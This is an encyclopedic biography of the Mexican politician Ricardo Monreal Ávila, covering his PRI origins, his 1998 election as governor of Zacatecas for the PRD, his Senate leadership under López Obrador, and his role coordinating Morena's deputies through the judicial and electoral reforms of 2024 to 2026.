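# Ricardo Monreal Ávila: his political career and his bills on artificial intelligence

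## From law teacher to governor of Zacatecas, 1960 to 2004

Ricardo Monreal Ávila (born 19 September 1960 in Fresnillo, Zacatecas) is a Mexican lawyer and politician. He leads the federal deputies of the National Regeneration Movement (Morena), the party that Andrés Manuel López Obrador founded and that has governed Mexico since December 2018. Monreal governed the northern state of Zacatecas from 1998 to 2004, and later ran a borough of Mexico City and led Morena's senators. He has put forward bills on artificial intelligence since February 2024 and has held his present seat since 1 September 2024. He may seek another term. Núñez (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Considera Monreal reelección como diputado*, that Morena's leaders had raised re-election in 2027 with him and that he had asked them for time.

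The Mexican Congress consists of a 500-member Chamber of Deputies and a 128-member Senate. Voters elect 300 of the deputies in single-member districts, and the parties fill the other 200 seats from lists, in proportion to their votes. In each chamber, a coordinator leads each party's legislators, and the coordinators agree on the agenda and appointments through a Political Coordination Board (the Jucopo). Monreal is both a coordinator and the president of his chamber's Jucopo, as Escandón (2026) noted in June in *La 4T va a mantener la mayoría legislativa*. An ordinary law needs a simple majority in each chamber. A constitutional amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the legislators present in each chamber and then the approval of a majority of the state legislatures, so a coordinator seeking one has to keep his own party united and usually find allies as well.

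### Law, the countryside and the PRI

Monreal studied law at the Autonomous University of Zacatecas, specialising in administrative law. He then did master's and doctoral work in constitutional law at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), and he taught law for several years. Vocero's *El legislador partició en el Parlamento Juvenil*, a news item about a talk he gave to young people at the Senate, credits him with 38 books, including work on the constitution and on reform of the financial system. He has also written a book on artificial intelligence.

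The fullest account of Monreal's early career is *La selección de candidatos como estrategia para el triunfo electoral*, an undergraduate thesis at UNAM (Manríquez Fonseca, 2001). It needs to be read with some care because Manríquez Fonseca plainly admires Monreal, interviewed his close collaborators, and thanks the Zacatecas state government's office in Mexico City for its help. The thesis's lists of posts and vote tables are more useful than its praise.

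Monreal joined the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) in 1975, when he was fourteen or fifteen. The PRI had ruled Mexico since 1929 and would hold the presidency until 2000, so an ambitious young man in Zacatecas had almost no other route into politics. The party organised its supporters into three sectors: workers, peasants and a mixed "popular" group. Monreal rose through the peasant sector. He worked as a legal adviser in the federal agriculture ministry in 1979 and 1980 and in the agrarian reform ministry in 1981. From 1979 to 1984 he was secretary for union affairs in the Zacatecas league of agrarian communities and peasant unions. Between 1983 and 1994 he held several posts in the National Peasant Confederation, the PRI's organisation for the countryside.

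Monreal also held elected office. He was a town councillor in Fresnillo in 1986 and a federal deputy from 1988 to 1991, and he presided over the Chamber of Deputies for a month in the spring of 1991. He then led the PRI in Zacatecas in 1991 and 1992. Mexican senators run with an alternate, who takes the seat if they leave it. Monreal was the alternate of Arturo Romo, a leader of the Confederation of Mexican Workers, and took his Senate seat when Romo left to run for governor in 1992. In 1995 and 1996 Monreal represented the PRI on the council of the Federal Electoral Institute, the body that ran national elections, and in 1997 he returned to the Chamber as deputy leader of the PRI group.

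Manríquez Fonseca thinks Monreal's short time as state party leader mattered most. Monreal reorganised the PRI's local machinery and put his own people into it, and the leaders who followed left them there. His years in the peasant organisations gave him ties to rural communities and to *caciques*, the local bosses who could deliver votes. He was strong among the party's activists and had friends in the capital, but he had no post in the state government of Romo, the governor he wanted to succeed, and was not part of Romo's circle.

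### The refused nomination

The PRI's top leaders picked its candidates for governor, a practice that Mexicans call the *dedazo*, from the pointing of a finger. In 1992 President Carlos Salinas had picked Romo for Zacatecas. Other groups in the state party disliked the choice but accepted it, because losers who kept quiet could expect another post and another chance.

Monreal spent about three years preparing for the 1998 contest by courting PRI mayors and state legislators, according to *The 1998 Mexican State Elections* (Klesner, 1999), a report for a Washington research centre. An agreement between two former rivals, Romo and Genaro Borrego, stood in his way. Borrego, governor from 1986 to 1992, had helped Monreal's early rise and had kept his distance from Romo. But Romo had nobody in his own circle with much public appeal, and both men wanted influence in the 2000 presidential race,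 so they settled on José Olvera, a politician from Borrego's network whom Romo's people could accept.

Emilio Chuayffet, the interior minister and Monreal's best protector in the capital, lost his job around the turn of 1998. His successor, Francisco Labastida, offered Monreal an undersecretary's post in the agrarian reform ministry, an embassy or some other position if he would drop his bid. Monreal refused. He later told the weekly *Proceso* that Labastida had also warned him of a "black file", and that the PRI's national president, Mariano Palacios, used it during the campaign to link him to drug trafficking. This is Monreal's account, which Manríquez Fonseca repeats. The accusation warrants caution because it came from a party that was trying to beat him.

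His support inside the PRI was weaker than it had looked. Monreal said that 44 of the party's municipal committees supported him, in a state with 56 municipalities. In late January 1998, ten state legislators announced that they would resign from the PRI if he was not the candidate, but they then backed Olvera.

In February Monreal left the party and called on all the other parties, and on citizens' groups, to form a common front. The state electoral institute ruled out a joint candidacy for governor, so he had to pick one party. The conservative National Action Party (PAN) was the obvious choice, with about a third of voters' preferences by Manríquez Fonseca's figures, but it required him to become a member and campaign without allies. Monreal chose the centre-left Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD), which had won only 14% at the previous election.

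Manríquez Fonseca takes this as a test of principle that Monreal passed, since he gave up the easier victory for a broader alliance. A less flattering explanation fits the facts at least as well. The PAN wanted to absorb him, whereas the PRD let him keep his independence, and Klesner points out that he ran on the PRD ticket without joining the party. He could bring his own network from the PRI and add to it. El Barzón, an organisation with around 12,000 members in the state, joined him, as did the Green party, which lost its registration by doing so. The Labor Party had been willing to join the alliance but withdrew when the PRD registered him, and ran José Narro instead.

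### The vote of July 1998

Zacatecas looked like one of the PRI's safest states. The party's candidate for governor won 94% of the vote there in 1986 and about two thirds in 1992. In the 1994 presidential election, the PRI won its highest share of the vote in Zacatecas. In 1997, the party lost its majority in the federal Chamber of Deputies but still won every district in the state.

On 5 July 1998 Monreal beat Olvera by 202,912 votes to 172,945. That is 44.67% against 38.07%, and it is the origin of the 44.6% or 44.7% that most accounts give. (Manríquez Fonseca also prints two other figures for Monreal, 44.28% and 44.88%, without explaining the difference. None of them changes the result.) Voters chose a state congress and municipal governments on the same day, which makes it possible to separate the candidate from his party:

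| Party | Governor | State deputies | Municipal governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRD | 44.67% | 34.88% | 35.67% |
| PRI | 38.07% | 37.80% | 37.07% |
| PAN | 12.86% | 17.59% | 20.44% |
| Labor Party | 4.39% | 5.71% | 5.86% |

The PRI's share barely changes between columns, while the PRD's is almost ten points lower where Monreal wasn't on the ballot. Klesner estimates that nearly a quarter of Monreal's voters backed PRI or PAN candidates for the state congress. Narro, who had run against Monreal, similarly said in an interview for the thesis that many PRI supporters stayed in their party, voting for Monreal as governor and for the PRI in every other race. The steady PRI share is consistent with this, since votes from elsewhere could have offset the party's losses to Monreal in the governor's race, but the table alone doesn't show who switched.

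Monreal's home town, Fresnillo, decided the election. It was the municipality with the most voters, and he took 70% there to Olvera's just under 20%. Without Fresnillo, Olvera would have won the state by 168,996 votes to 165,104, on the slightly larger of the counts in Manríquez Fonseca's thesis. Although Monreal had risen through the peasant organisations, he won the towns by 50% to 33% and lost the countryside by 36% to 46%. The PRI's rural machine was still stronger than the support he had built among rural voters.

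### Why the defeat mattered to the PRI

The PRI worried less about losing one thinly populated state than about how it had lost. Monreal showed that a politician passed over by the leadership could take his following to a weak opposition party and win. That made the old bargain, in which losers waited their turn, much harder to enforce.

In November, the PRD and its allies narrowly won Tlaxcala too, with Alfonso Sánchez Anaya as their candidate. Zacatecas and Tlaxcala were the PRD's first two governorships, as The New York Times reported at the time, and both winners had left the PRI within the year. The PRD had done well in Oaxaca and Tamaulipas in 1997 but won neither governorship in 1998, according to a review of that year's elections in Este País (2010), and its vote fell in Tamaulipas.

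Nominating a PRI defector did not guarantee the PRD a win, though. In Durango, which voted on the same day as Zacatecas, Máximo Gámiz Parral also left the PRI after it refused him the nomination, ran for the PRD, and came fourth. Monreal had a large personal following and faced a divided local PRI, and that division may have helped him as much as his following did.

Klesner thought the 1998 elections showed that it mattered how parties choose candidates. The PRI won the governorship of Chihuahua back from the PAN after holding a primary, but lost its stronghold of Zacatecas after its leaders imposed a candidate. He did not think primaries would solve the problem, since Tlaxcala had held one too, and Sánchez Anaya had walked out beforehand, saying that party bosses had rigged it. Klesner also thought that if the PRD kept recruiting candidates from the PRI, its long-standing members would have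 to give up nominations they had waited for, and its already loose programme would become looser.

Critics at the time questioned how much had changed. In a headline the week before the vote, *Proceso* described the choice as one between Olvera's old PRI and Monreal's new PRI in PRD colours. Monreal presented his campaign as a fight for democracy and called his victory "the second taking of Zacatecas", after the 1914 battle in which revolutionary troops captured the city. Even Manríquez Fonseca notes dryly in a footnote that Monreal found out his party was authoritarian when it failed to pick him. He concludes that patronage and local bosses still played a part in the 1998 election, perhaps in a more modern form.

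### Governor, 1998 to 2004

Monreal took office on 12 September 1998 as the first governor of Zacatecas from an opposition party. His appointments reflected how he had won, with posts going to both old PRI allies and PRD politicians. He gave the finance and planning ministry to Guillermo Huízar Carranza, from the group that had worked with him in the peasant confederation and the state PRI. Raymundo Cárdenas, who had wanted the PRD nomination for himself, became secretary general of government, and Armando Cruz Palomino, a former leader of the state PRD, took education. In return for their support, the Greens had asked for a state body for the environment and natural resources and a compulsory primary-school textbook on ecology.

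His power as governor was limited because his allies were a minority in the state congress. Voters had split their ballots, electing him governor but giving the PRI 11 of the 18 legislative districts, against six for the PRD and one for the PAN. The PRI had also won about 35 of the 56 municipalities.

Monreal was also constrained by money, because Mexican states raise little revenue of their own and depend largely on federal transfers. Klesner describes how, under the PRI, the federal government could punish uncooperative state and local governments by delaying their share. Monreal governed for two years under a PRI president, Ernesto Zedillo, and for almost four under Vicente Fox of the PAN, so the PRD never controlled federal spending during his term. He therefore needed good working relations with his opponents in the capital, many of whom he knew from his two decades in the PRI.

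Governors of Zacatecas serve a single six-year term, so Monreal handed over to Amalia García in September 2004. She was also a member of the PRD but, unlike him, came from the party's own ranks. She had hoped to be its candidate in 1998 and had supported Monreal when he got the nomination. The PRD lost the state to the PRI in 2010, and Monreal's brother David has been governor, for Morena, since 2021.

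### Four parties in eleven years, 2004 to 2015

After leaving office, Monreal briefly considered running for the PRD's 2006 presidential nomination but instead joined the campaign of López Obrador, until recently the head of government of Mexico City. López Obrador narrowly lost the election. On the same day, Monreal won a Senate seat from the PRD's national list, so he did not have to win a state.

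He left the PRD in 2008 for the Labor Party, which had run a candidate against him ten years earlier. He moved to Citizens' Movement in 2012 and to Morena in 2015, his fifth party in forty years, counting the PRI. The later moves look more consistent, and less like plain opportunism, when one looks at which candidate the parties backed. In 2006, the Labor Party and Citizens' Movement (then called Convergence) both supported López Obrador, and they did so again in 2012, when he lost a second time. López Obrador then left the PRD and turned Morena, until then a civil association, into a party, registered in 2014.

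## Cuauhtémoc borough and the leadership of Morena's senators, 2015 to 2024

Morena ran in its first elections in June 2015, with Monreal as its candidate to head Cuauhtémoc, the central borough of Mexico City. About half a million people lived there, and far more came in every day to work, trade or protest. The borough includes the National Palace, the historic centre, the office towers of Paseo de la Reforma, the fashionable Roma and Condesa neighbourhoods and the street markets of Tepito.

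Borough heads had limited powers. They could not levy taxes, the city's Legislative Assembly set their budgets, and the city government controlled the police. They were responsible for street lighting, paving, rubbish collection, parks and public markets. They also issued building and business permits and sent out inspectors. Cuauhtémoc was full of shops, bars and building sites, so the permits gave its borough head much of his influence.

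Monreal's win was part of a wider breakthrough for Morena. According to El Universal's *PRD may lose 11 14 delegations where it rules* (2015), the official quick count had Morena ahead in five of the capital's sixteen boroughs, including Cuauhtémoc and Tlalpan, where Claudia Sheinbaum was its candidate. The PRD had governed nearly all sixteen. *Las elecciones locales en la ciudad de México en 2015* (2015) adds that the split in the left's vote helped the PRI and the PAN win boroughs too.

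Two months into Monreal's term, the borough's residents voted on a city government plan to build an elevated park with shops above Avenida Chapultepec. The capital's electoral institute (IEDF) had never before organised such a vote in a borough, according to its *Informe de actividades 2015*. Around 22,000 people took part. They rejected the plan by nearly two to one, and the city government dropped it.

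The social programmes are harder to judge. TEPJF's *SRE-PSC-178/2022* (2022), a federal electoral tribunal ruling, transcribes a 2022 video promoting Monreal. The video credits him with monthly payments or small loans for women heading households and with renovating the childcare centres in the borough's markets, but it gives no costs or numbers of beneficiaries.

### Losing to Sheinbaum, and staying

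Monreal wanted to govern the whole city next. Morena settled contested nominations by opinion poll, and in August 2017 its leaders announced that Sheinbaum had beaten Monreal, Martí Batres and Mario Delgado. Monreal disputed the result and demanded that the party publish the poll. For weeks he hinted that he might leave, and other parties courted him, but he stayed.

Monreal had faced much the same choice in Zacatecas in 1998 and had left his party. In later speeches he emphasised his 25 years at López Obrador's side, but staying also made more sense in 2017 than it had in 1998, because any party that took him in would have been running against López Obrador, the favourite for the presidency.

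López Obrador made Monreal one of his five regional campaign coordinators, and Morena gave him a Senate candidacy. On 11 July 2018, ten days after López Obrador's landslide, the party named him coordinator of its senators. Monreal later said in a speech in Guanajuato, which TEPJF transcribed, that López Obrador's vote had carried many of the senators into office. He led the group until June 2023 and again from late 2023 until the legislature ended in August 2024. Eduardo Ramírez, a senator from Chiapas, led it in between.

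### A majority without two thirds

Morena and its two allies, the Labor Party and the Social Encounter Party, had won 69 seats, enough to pass ordinary laws. In March 2021, the three parties passed López Obrador's electricity law, which favoured the state power company over private generators, by 68 votes to 58, as Energy Magazine reported. A constitutional reform needed 86 votes in a full chamber, 18 more than the electricity law received.

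López Obrador wanted many constitutional reforms, and Monreal had to find the missing votes among the opposition. In the Guanajuato speech, Monreal said 80% of constitutional reforms had passed unanimously. He was promoting his own record to a friendly crowd, but the National Guard reform shows how he could win unanimous support.

### The National Guard, 2019

López Obrador asked Congress for a new national force to fight crime, built largely from the army and navy. The Chamber of Deputies passed a first version in January 2019. Human rights groups and the opposition feared that it would make military policing permanent, and the PAN was the most hostile party. After days of negotiation, Monreal and the other coordinators reached an agreement in the early hours of 21 February, as Mexico News Daily's *Senators negotiate unanimous agreement on new national guard* reported that day.

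Monreal made two main concessions. The Guard would be a civilian police body under the security ministry, with training based on what the decree, published by Gobierno de México, calls a police doctrine. The president could use soldiers and marines for public security for only five years, while the Guard took shape. During that period, their role had to be "extraordinary, regulated, controlled, subordinated and complementary", conditions based on a judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights against Mexico.

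The Senate approved the text that day by 127 votes to none, with no abstentions, according to *Creación de una Guardia Nacional de naturaleza estrictamente civil, representa un avance* (2019), in which the capital's human rights commission (CDHDF) praised the senators for listening. A week later the deputies accepted the Senate's version with one vote against, according to Plaza de Armas' *Diputados aprueban Guardia Nacional*. Amnesty International closed its urgent campaign. According to its *El Congreso mexicano aprueba reforma de seguridad* (2019), the new text no longer contained the most worrying provisions and could be a first step towards an orderly withdrawal of the army if the government applied it properly.

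The jurist Cárdenas Gracia (2019), in *El debate sobre la Guardia Nacional*, argued that security in a constitutional state belongs to civilian authorities, not the armed forces, and warned of the risks of the new National Guard. López Obrador had also gained more than the celebrations suggested. Chapa Koloffon and Gómez (2019), in *La Guardia Nacional civil*, thought the most important change for him was the temporary article, because it gave constitutional backing to five years of military policing.

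Chapa Koloffon and Gómez described the Guard as safely civilian because an earlier draft had barred soldiers on active duty from joining it. Their article carries a correction, since the version that the Senate passed left out the bar. They also doubted that the Guard could recruit fast enough, since at best half of police candidates pass the vetting, and warned that the country might therefore stay as dependent on the army.

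### Keeping the army on the streets, 2022

By 2022 the National Guard was legally civilian but operated under army leadership. In June Monreal told an audience in Guanajuato that López Obrador wanted to make it part of the defence ministry. He described this as a constitutional reform that would end the Guard's civilian character, and he expected a hard debate.

The government lacked the votes for such a reform and used an ordinary law instead. The Senate passed it on 9 September by 71 votes to 51, and Mexico News Daily reported that Monreal abstained because he doubted that it was legal. Palco Quintanarroense counted him as the only senator to abstain in the general vote. The law had enough votes to pass without his. His doubt proved well founded in April 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down the transfer of the Guard to the army.

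A PRI deputy had proposed a separate constitutional reform to let the armed forces do police work for nine years instead of five, until 2028. This time Monreal worked to pass the bill. He did not have a two-thirds majority when it reached the floor in September, so he had it sent back to committee. To win votes, he and his allies added regular reports to Congress, a joint committee of the two chambers to review them, and a permanent fund for state and municipal police.

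The Senate approved the reform on 4 October by 87 votes to 40, two more than it needed. Most PRI senators voted in favour, but their coordinator, Miguel Ángel Osorio Chong, voted against, as did the PAN and Citizens' Movement. In 2019 Osorio Chong had praised the Guard agreement for its counterbalances and parliamentary control.

Monreal had reached the first agreement by giving his opponents a date for the army's withdrawal. The second postponed that date, and he passed it by splitting the opposition with much smaller concessions. His two votes in the autumn of 2022 can be reconciled, because he objected to the method and not to soldiers doing police work. He accepted a longer military role when the constitution provided for it, but withheld his vote when an ordinary law seemed to contradict the constitution.

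### The break with López Obrador's circle

By then Monreal was on poor terms with the people around López Obrador. The trouble began in June 2021, when Morena lost several boroughs in the capital, including Cuauhtémoc. Party colleagues accused him of helping the opposition's candidate there, which he denied. He told reporters that Morena had won 11 of the 15 governorships at stake and that he saw no defeat, according to Vocero. López Obrador stopped inviting him to the National Palace.

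On 22 December 2021, police in Veracruz, a state that Morena governed, arrested José Manuel del Río Virgen, the technical secretary of the Senate's Jucopo and a close aide to Monreal. State prosecutors accused him of involvement in the murder of René Tovar, a mayoral candidate for Citizens' Movement, del Río's own party. Monreal insisted his aide was innocent and called the arrest political. He also supported a special Senate committee to investigate abuses of justice in Veracruz.

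That put Monreal in open conflict with a Morena governor, Cuitláhuac García, and López Obrador took García's side. Several of Monreal's own senators also opposed the committee. Del Río spent about six months in prison before a federal judge's decision led to his release in June 2022. The release supported Monreal's complaint that the case was weak, but it did not settle whether anyone had ordered the arrest to hurt Monreal.

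### Plan B

López Obrador also wanted to reshape the National Electoral Institute (INE), which runs Mexico's elections and which he regarded as expensive and biased. His constitutional reform failed in the Chamber of Deputies in early December 2022. The deputies then passed ordinary laws, known as Plan B, with many of the same aims. The INE's president, Lorenzo Córdova, warned that the plan would eliminate almost 85% of the institute's professional electoral posts.

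Monreal first tried to change the text. According to the columnist Vizcaíno, he gave Adán Augusto López, the interior secretary, 70 articles that he considered unconstitutional, out of the 457 that the deputies had approved. He had grouped them into 21 blocks, and the government accepted his changes to six. (López was also a rival for the presidency, and the two men would later fall out over Senate contracts.)

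The Senate approved the laws on the night of 14 December by 69 votes to 53. Monreal voted against them, as did one other Morena senator, Rafael Espino (Melgar, 2022, *Aprueba Senado en lo general Plan B de reforma electoral*). The opposition had hoped for twelve defectors. With the same attendance, nine more defectors would have defeated the laws, but Monreal did not ask his group to follow him. He called his vote "a strictly personal matter" (quoted in Courthouse News).

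He set out his reasons in a long written dissent. Monreal Ávila (2022), in *Voto particular respecto del dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Gobernación*, listed 21 ways in which he thought the bill broke the constitution. Several concerned fair competition and the INE's ability to do its work:

- Governments could have run information campaigns about public services during election campaigns, which he thought would give the party in power an advantage.
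- The INE's district offices could have become temporary. Monreal replied that the constitution itself provides for the districts, and that work such as updating electoral boundaries and voter cards never stops.
- The bill merged departments without any study of what their staff did. He pointed out that lawyers could not easily take over the work of accountants.

Some of Monreal's other objections would have kept people from voting. The bill gave the vote to prisoners awaiting trial and let people with permanent disabilities vote at home. Monreal thought home voting was a good idea, but he argued that both measures needed a constitutional amendment. Vocero reported the day before the vote on the bill that he also praised parts of the plan, such as electronic voting. In his dissent, Monreal argues as a constitutional lawyer and does not simply defend the INE.

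His sharpest argument was about procedure. As Vocero's *Comparte documento que contiene razones del voto particular que presentó* summarises it, the deputies had agreed to skip the usual stages for two bills that copied López Obrador's drafts word for word. The text they then debated contained substantial changes, which the deputy presenting it described only as some adjustments. Hours later, a new version of the chamber's gazette, with the same number, replaced the original. Monreal therefore believed that the deputies had never agreed to skip those stages for the bill they passed, and that the Supreme Court could annul it.

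In May 2023 the Court struck down the first part, on government advertising and the liabilities of public officials, by nine votes to two. The reason was "clear violations" of legislative procedure, a phrase quoted in Vocero's *Por violaciones en el procedimiento legislativo cancelan iniciativa del Presidente*. In June the Court annulled the rest on similar grounds. Monreal had been right about the procedure, but the Court did not need to rule on his 21 points, so they remain his opinion.

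Opposition leaders were delighted. Jorge Álvarez Máynez of Citizens' Movement called Monreal the first coordinator of a governing party in Mexican history to fight a president's bill, according to El Norte's *Reconoce oposición a Monreal por votar contra 'Plan B'* (2022). That was an overstatement, because Monreal let the majority he led pass the bill, kept his post and declared himself loyal to López Obrador's programme. He also hoped to become president, which gave him good reason to stand out. But he had taken a similar position on the National Guard three months earlier, and the Court's rulings suggest that his legal worries were more than a pretext.

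The last Plan B laws came back to the Senate in February 2023. Senators removed the "eternal life" clause, which would have let large parties pass votes to small allies to keep them registered. La Jornada (2023) reported final approval on the 22nd. Monreal objected to the committees dropping the clause without a vote, according to N+'s *Comisiones del Senado excluyen la votación de la 'cláusula de vida eterna'* (2023).

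### Campaigning before the campaign

Mexican law limits when politicians may seek a nomination and forbids officials from using their positions to promote themselves. By mid-2022, all of Morena's presidential hopefuls were acting in ways that might break these rules. The INE ordered several of them, including Monreal, to stay away from party rallies, as noted in MVS Noticias' *TEPJF Adán Augusto no incurrió en actos anticipados de campaña* (2022).

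The PAN filed a complaint about Monreal's tour in Guanajuato on 21 and 22 June. Officially he was presenting two of his books, one on the countryside and one on the constitutional reforms since 2018. Seven or eight Morena senators went with him. Crowds chanted "president", an announcer spoke of the Monreal road to 2024, and the mayor of Silao welcomed him as Mexico's future president. Monreal argued that these were private academic events, that a citizen had organised them, and that he had paid his own way.

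On 13 October the tribunal's specialised chamber cleared him unanimously. The judges found no explicit request for support in Monreal's speeches, nor any words that clearly amounted to one. They held that he was not responsible for what the crowd, the announcer or the mayor had said. The election process would not begin until September 2023, which also counted against the complaint. The judges found no misuse of public money.

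The test was narrow, and Gabriela Villafuerte, the judge who had drafted the ruling, wrote separately that politicians were creating a permanent campaign that the law did not foresee. She urged Congress to regulate it. By January 2023, the tribunal had ruled against Monreal once and against Sheinbaum 15 times, according to Tejado Dondé's *¿Pueden los tribunales retirar candidaturas a los aspirantes presidenciales?* In May the tribunal cleared Monreal, Sheinbaum and other hopefuls in another group of cases, according to La Jornada's *Descarta TEPJF actos anticipados de campaña de corcholatas de Morena* (2023).

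### The 2023 contest

Morena again chose its presidential candidate by poll, and required the contenders to leave their posts first. Monreal gave up the Senate leadership in June 2023 to compete against Sheinbaum, the former foreign minister Marcelo Ebrard, Adán Augusto López and one candidate from each of two allied parties. A press poll from that spring, reported by Política (2023), put Monreal far behind at 6%, with Sheinbaum at 45% and Ebrard at 29%.

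The campaign hardly changed that. When Morena announced the results on 6 September, Sheinbaum had won and Monreal was last of the six, with about 6%. Ebrard came second with 25.8% and alleged pressure on the people interviewed. Punto de Vista Internacional (2023) found Ebrard's case weak because five polling firms, including one he had suggested, had produced similar results. Monreal accepted his defeat, although he had disputed his loss to Sheinbaum six years earlier.

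He joined Sheinbaum's campaign team and worked on organising the campaign in the states. Late in 2023 Ramírez left the Senate leadership to run for governor of Chiapas, and Monreal took it back. He presented his bill on artificial intelligence in February 2024, during his second period as leader. In June voters elected Sheinbaum president, and Monreal won a seat in the Chamber of Deputies through Morena's list.

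## Coordinator of Morena's deputies since 2024

Before its 2023 presidential contest, Morena promised leading posts to the contenders who would lose. Adán Augusto López became coordinator of its senators, and Monreal, who had come last, became coordinator of its deputies when the new Congress opened on 1 September 2024. Morena and its allies, the Labor Party and the Greens, held 364 of the Chamber's 500 seats, 30 more than two thirds. Monreal therefore didn't need opposition votes to pass constitutional reforms, as he had for every one in the Senate.

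### How the coalition reached two thirds

The three parties had won about 54% of the vote but received 73% of the seats. Most of the gap came from the single-member districts, where they ran joint candidates and won the great majority. Under the constitution, list seats may not lift a party's share of the Chamber more than eight percentage points above its share of the vote. The INE applied this limit to each party separately in August 2024, and the electoral tribunal upheld the result. The opposition wanted to apply it to the coalition, which would have limited the three parties to about 310 seats.

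Monreal was still defending the allocation in December 2026. According to Sociedad Noticias' *Ricardo Monreal defiende asignación de diputaciones de 2024* (2026), he cited INE decisions going back to 2015 and two tribunal rulings, and argued that nobody may change the rules once the results are known. He accepted that the system was open to legitimate debate and that Congress could amend it. The precedents support him, but coalition partners decide in advance which party each joint candidate will count for, so they can spread their winners to keep the largest party under the limit.

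What happened next strengthened the critics' case. Around the opening of the legislature, 17 deputies from the allied parties moved to Morena's group:

| Party | Seats allocated | After the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Morena | 236 | 253 |
| Greens | 77 | 62 |
| Labor Party | 51 | 49 |
| Coalition | 364 | 364 |

The moves took Morena past 250 seats. A party that holds an absolute majority by itself chairs the Jucopo for all three years of the legislature; otherwise, the chair rotates among the largest groups. Each coordinator on the Jucopo casts as many votes as his group has deputies, so Monreal can outvote all the others combined. The Jucopo sets the agenda, proposes appointments, nominates committee members, and divides money and staff among the party groups.

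Constitutional reforms need 334 votes in a full chamber. Morena's coalition would have 302 without the Greens and 315 without the Labor Party, so either ally can block a reform that the opposition also rejects.

### The judicial reform, September 2024

López Obrador wanted to pass one large reform before he left office on 1 October. In February 2024 he had proposed that voters elect all judges, including the justices of the Supreme Court, which had annulled Plan B and several of his other laws. The reform also cut the Court from eleven justices to nine and created a tribunal to discipline judges. A committee of the outgoing Chamber approved the text on 26 August, after amending it to spread the election of federal judges over two dates.

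The new Chamber took up the judicial reform on its third day. Striking court workers had blocked the building, so the deputies met in a sports centre. They passed the reform early on 4 September by 359 votes to 135, 29 more than they needed. The coalition had won only 83 Senate seats and needed 86 votes there. Two senators elected for the PRD had joined Morena, and Miguel Ángel Yunes Márquez of the PAN supplied the last vote on 11 September. A majority of state legislatures approved the reform within about a day, and López Obrador published it on 15 September.

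Opponents thought judges who owed their posts to voters and party machinery would find it harder to rule against the government. They also objected that committees named by the president, Congress and the judiciary would choose the candidates on the ballot, since Morena controlled the presidency and Congress. The American ambassador, Ken Salazar, called the direct election of judges a risk to Mexican democracy. Others complained about the speed of the process. Federal judges had ordered Congress to suspend it, but Monreal went ahead, arguing that no judge could stop Congress from amending the constitution.

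His main defence was that Morena had campaigned on the reform and won. He also promised court employees that they would keep their labour rights. Voters had months to consider the proposal, and a little over half of them supported the coalition, but the two-thirds rule exists to require wider agreement. Turnout at the first judicial election, on 1 June 2025, was only about 13%, which weakened the claim that the new judges would have a popular mandate.

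In October 2024 Monreal and other Morena leaders proposed another amendment, which bars the courts from reviewing constitutional changes. Congress and the states passed it in days. On 5 November the Supreme Court fell one vote short of the eight it needed to annul parts of the judicial reform. The courts can still annul ordinary laws for faulty procedure, one of the grounds on which Monreal had opposed Plan B. But his amendment removes that remedy for constitutional reforms, which his coalition now had the votes to pass alone.

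### The end of the autonomous regulators

In November 2024 Congress passed another of López Obrador's proposals, to abolish seven autonomous bodies. They included the transparency institute, the competition commission and the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT). Monreal's bill of February 2024 would have put the IFT in charge of artificial intelligence. Morena argued that the seven bodies were expensive and duplicated the work of ministries.

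Two institutions took over from the IFT. The Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency makes policy and answers directly to the president. A new Telecommunications Regulatory Commission, set up under a law of July 2025, issues licences and regulates companies. The law gives the commission technical independence but places it inside the agency. Critics saw a conflict of interest, since the federal government also owns a telecommunications company through the state power utility. The IFT closed in October 2025, when the commission began work.

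### The quarrel with Adán Augusto López

The first serious trouble inside the coalition came from Monreal's own party. In December 2024 he and López fell out over cuts to the Senate's 2025 budget. López then said he had found irregular contracts worth about 150 million pesos from Monreal's time as leader of the Senate. Monreal denied any wrongdoing and said he was willing to face an audit. President Sheinbaum said anyone with evidence of irregularities should report them.

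The interior secretary, Rosa Icela Rodríguez, brought the two men together that month, and they declared their differences settled. Proceso's *Sonrientes y abrazados* (2025) reports that on 17 January Monreal published a photograph of himself and López smiling and embracing. López's charge remains an accusation, since no audit result or court finding accompanied the reconciliation.

Their chambers still had to work together. That January, Proceso also reported that Monreal planned to take up about 40 laws to put the recent constitutional reforms into effect. He announced changes to the workers' housing fund reform, which meant sending the bill back to the Senate.

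### Three brothers and one state

In February 2025 Sheinbaum proposed a constitutional ban on relatives succeeding each other in elected office, to start with the 2027 elections. Monreal's brother Saúl, a senator and former mayor of Fresnillo, wanted to succeed another brother, David, whose term as governor of Zacatecas ends in 2027. The Senate postponed the ban to 2030, which would have let Saúl run.

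The journalist Loret de Mola (2025), in *Ricardo Monreal niega que haya nepotismo en su familia*, pointed out that the Monreals could become the first three brothers to govern the same Mexican state. Monreal replied that nepotism means a superior giving a relative a post, whereas voters had elected both David and Saúl. His definition covers appointments but leaves out the subject of Sheinbaum's proposal, which was families using one elected office to win the next.

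In an interview with Milenio, however, reproduced in the Cámara de Diputados' *No sería correcto que Saúl sucediera a David en gobierno de Zacatecas* (2025), Monreal said he personally thought it would not be right for Saúl to succeed their brother David as governor of Zacatecas. He had earlier told Loret de Mola that he supported the reform "as it was". He also said he would respect the committees' decision, and noted that his deputies were divided. In March, the Chamber accepted the Senate's date of 2030.

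Morena then adopted its own rule, starting in 2027, which blocked Saúl as its candidate anyway. Reports collected with Proceso's *Saúl Monreal descarta pedir licencia por sus aspiraciones a la gubernatura* (2026) follow the argument over the next months. In September 2025 Saúl said he would be governor, whatever the obstacles, if the people of Zacatecas wanted it. Ricardo called him "a rebel with a cause" and trusted that he would not commit political suicide. In February 2026, after Saúl said that no party statute was above the will of the people, Ricardo said he would ask him to reconsider for the sake of unity. Saúl was still pursuing the candidacy in April, when he said the decision was up to the leaders of the allied parties.

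Ricardo had won the same governorship in 1998 by leaving a party that refused to nominate him. Now he was responsible for holding a coalition together, and another Monreal running against Morena in Zacatecas would have damaged his position.

### The electoral reform of 2026

Sheinbaum's electoral reform strained the alliance more than any earlier bill. She planned to change the list seats in Congress and regulate artificial intelligence in campaigns. Small parties depend heavily on list seats, so she was asking the Greens and the Labor Party to vote for changes that could reduce their seats. Monreal expected the reform to pass in March and urged the three parties to stay united, according to Infobae's *Reforma electoral incluirá medidas sobre uso de IA en campañas* (2026).

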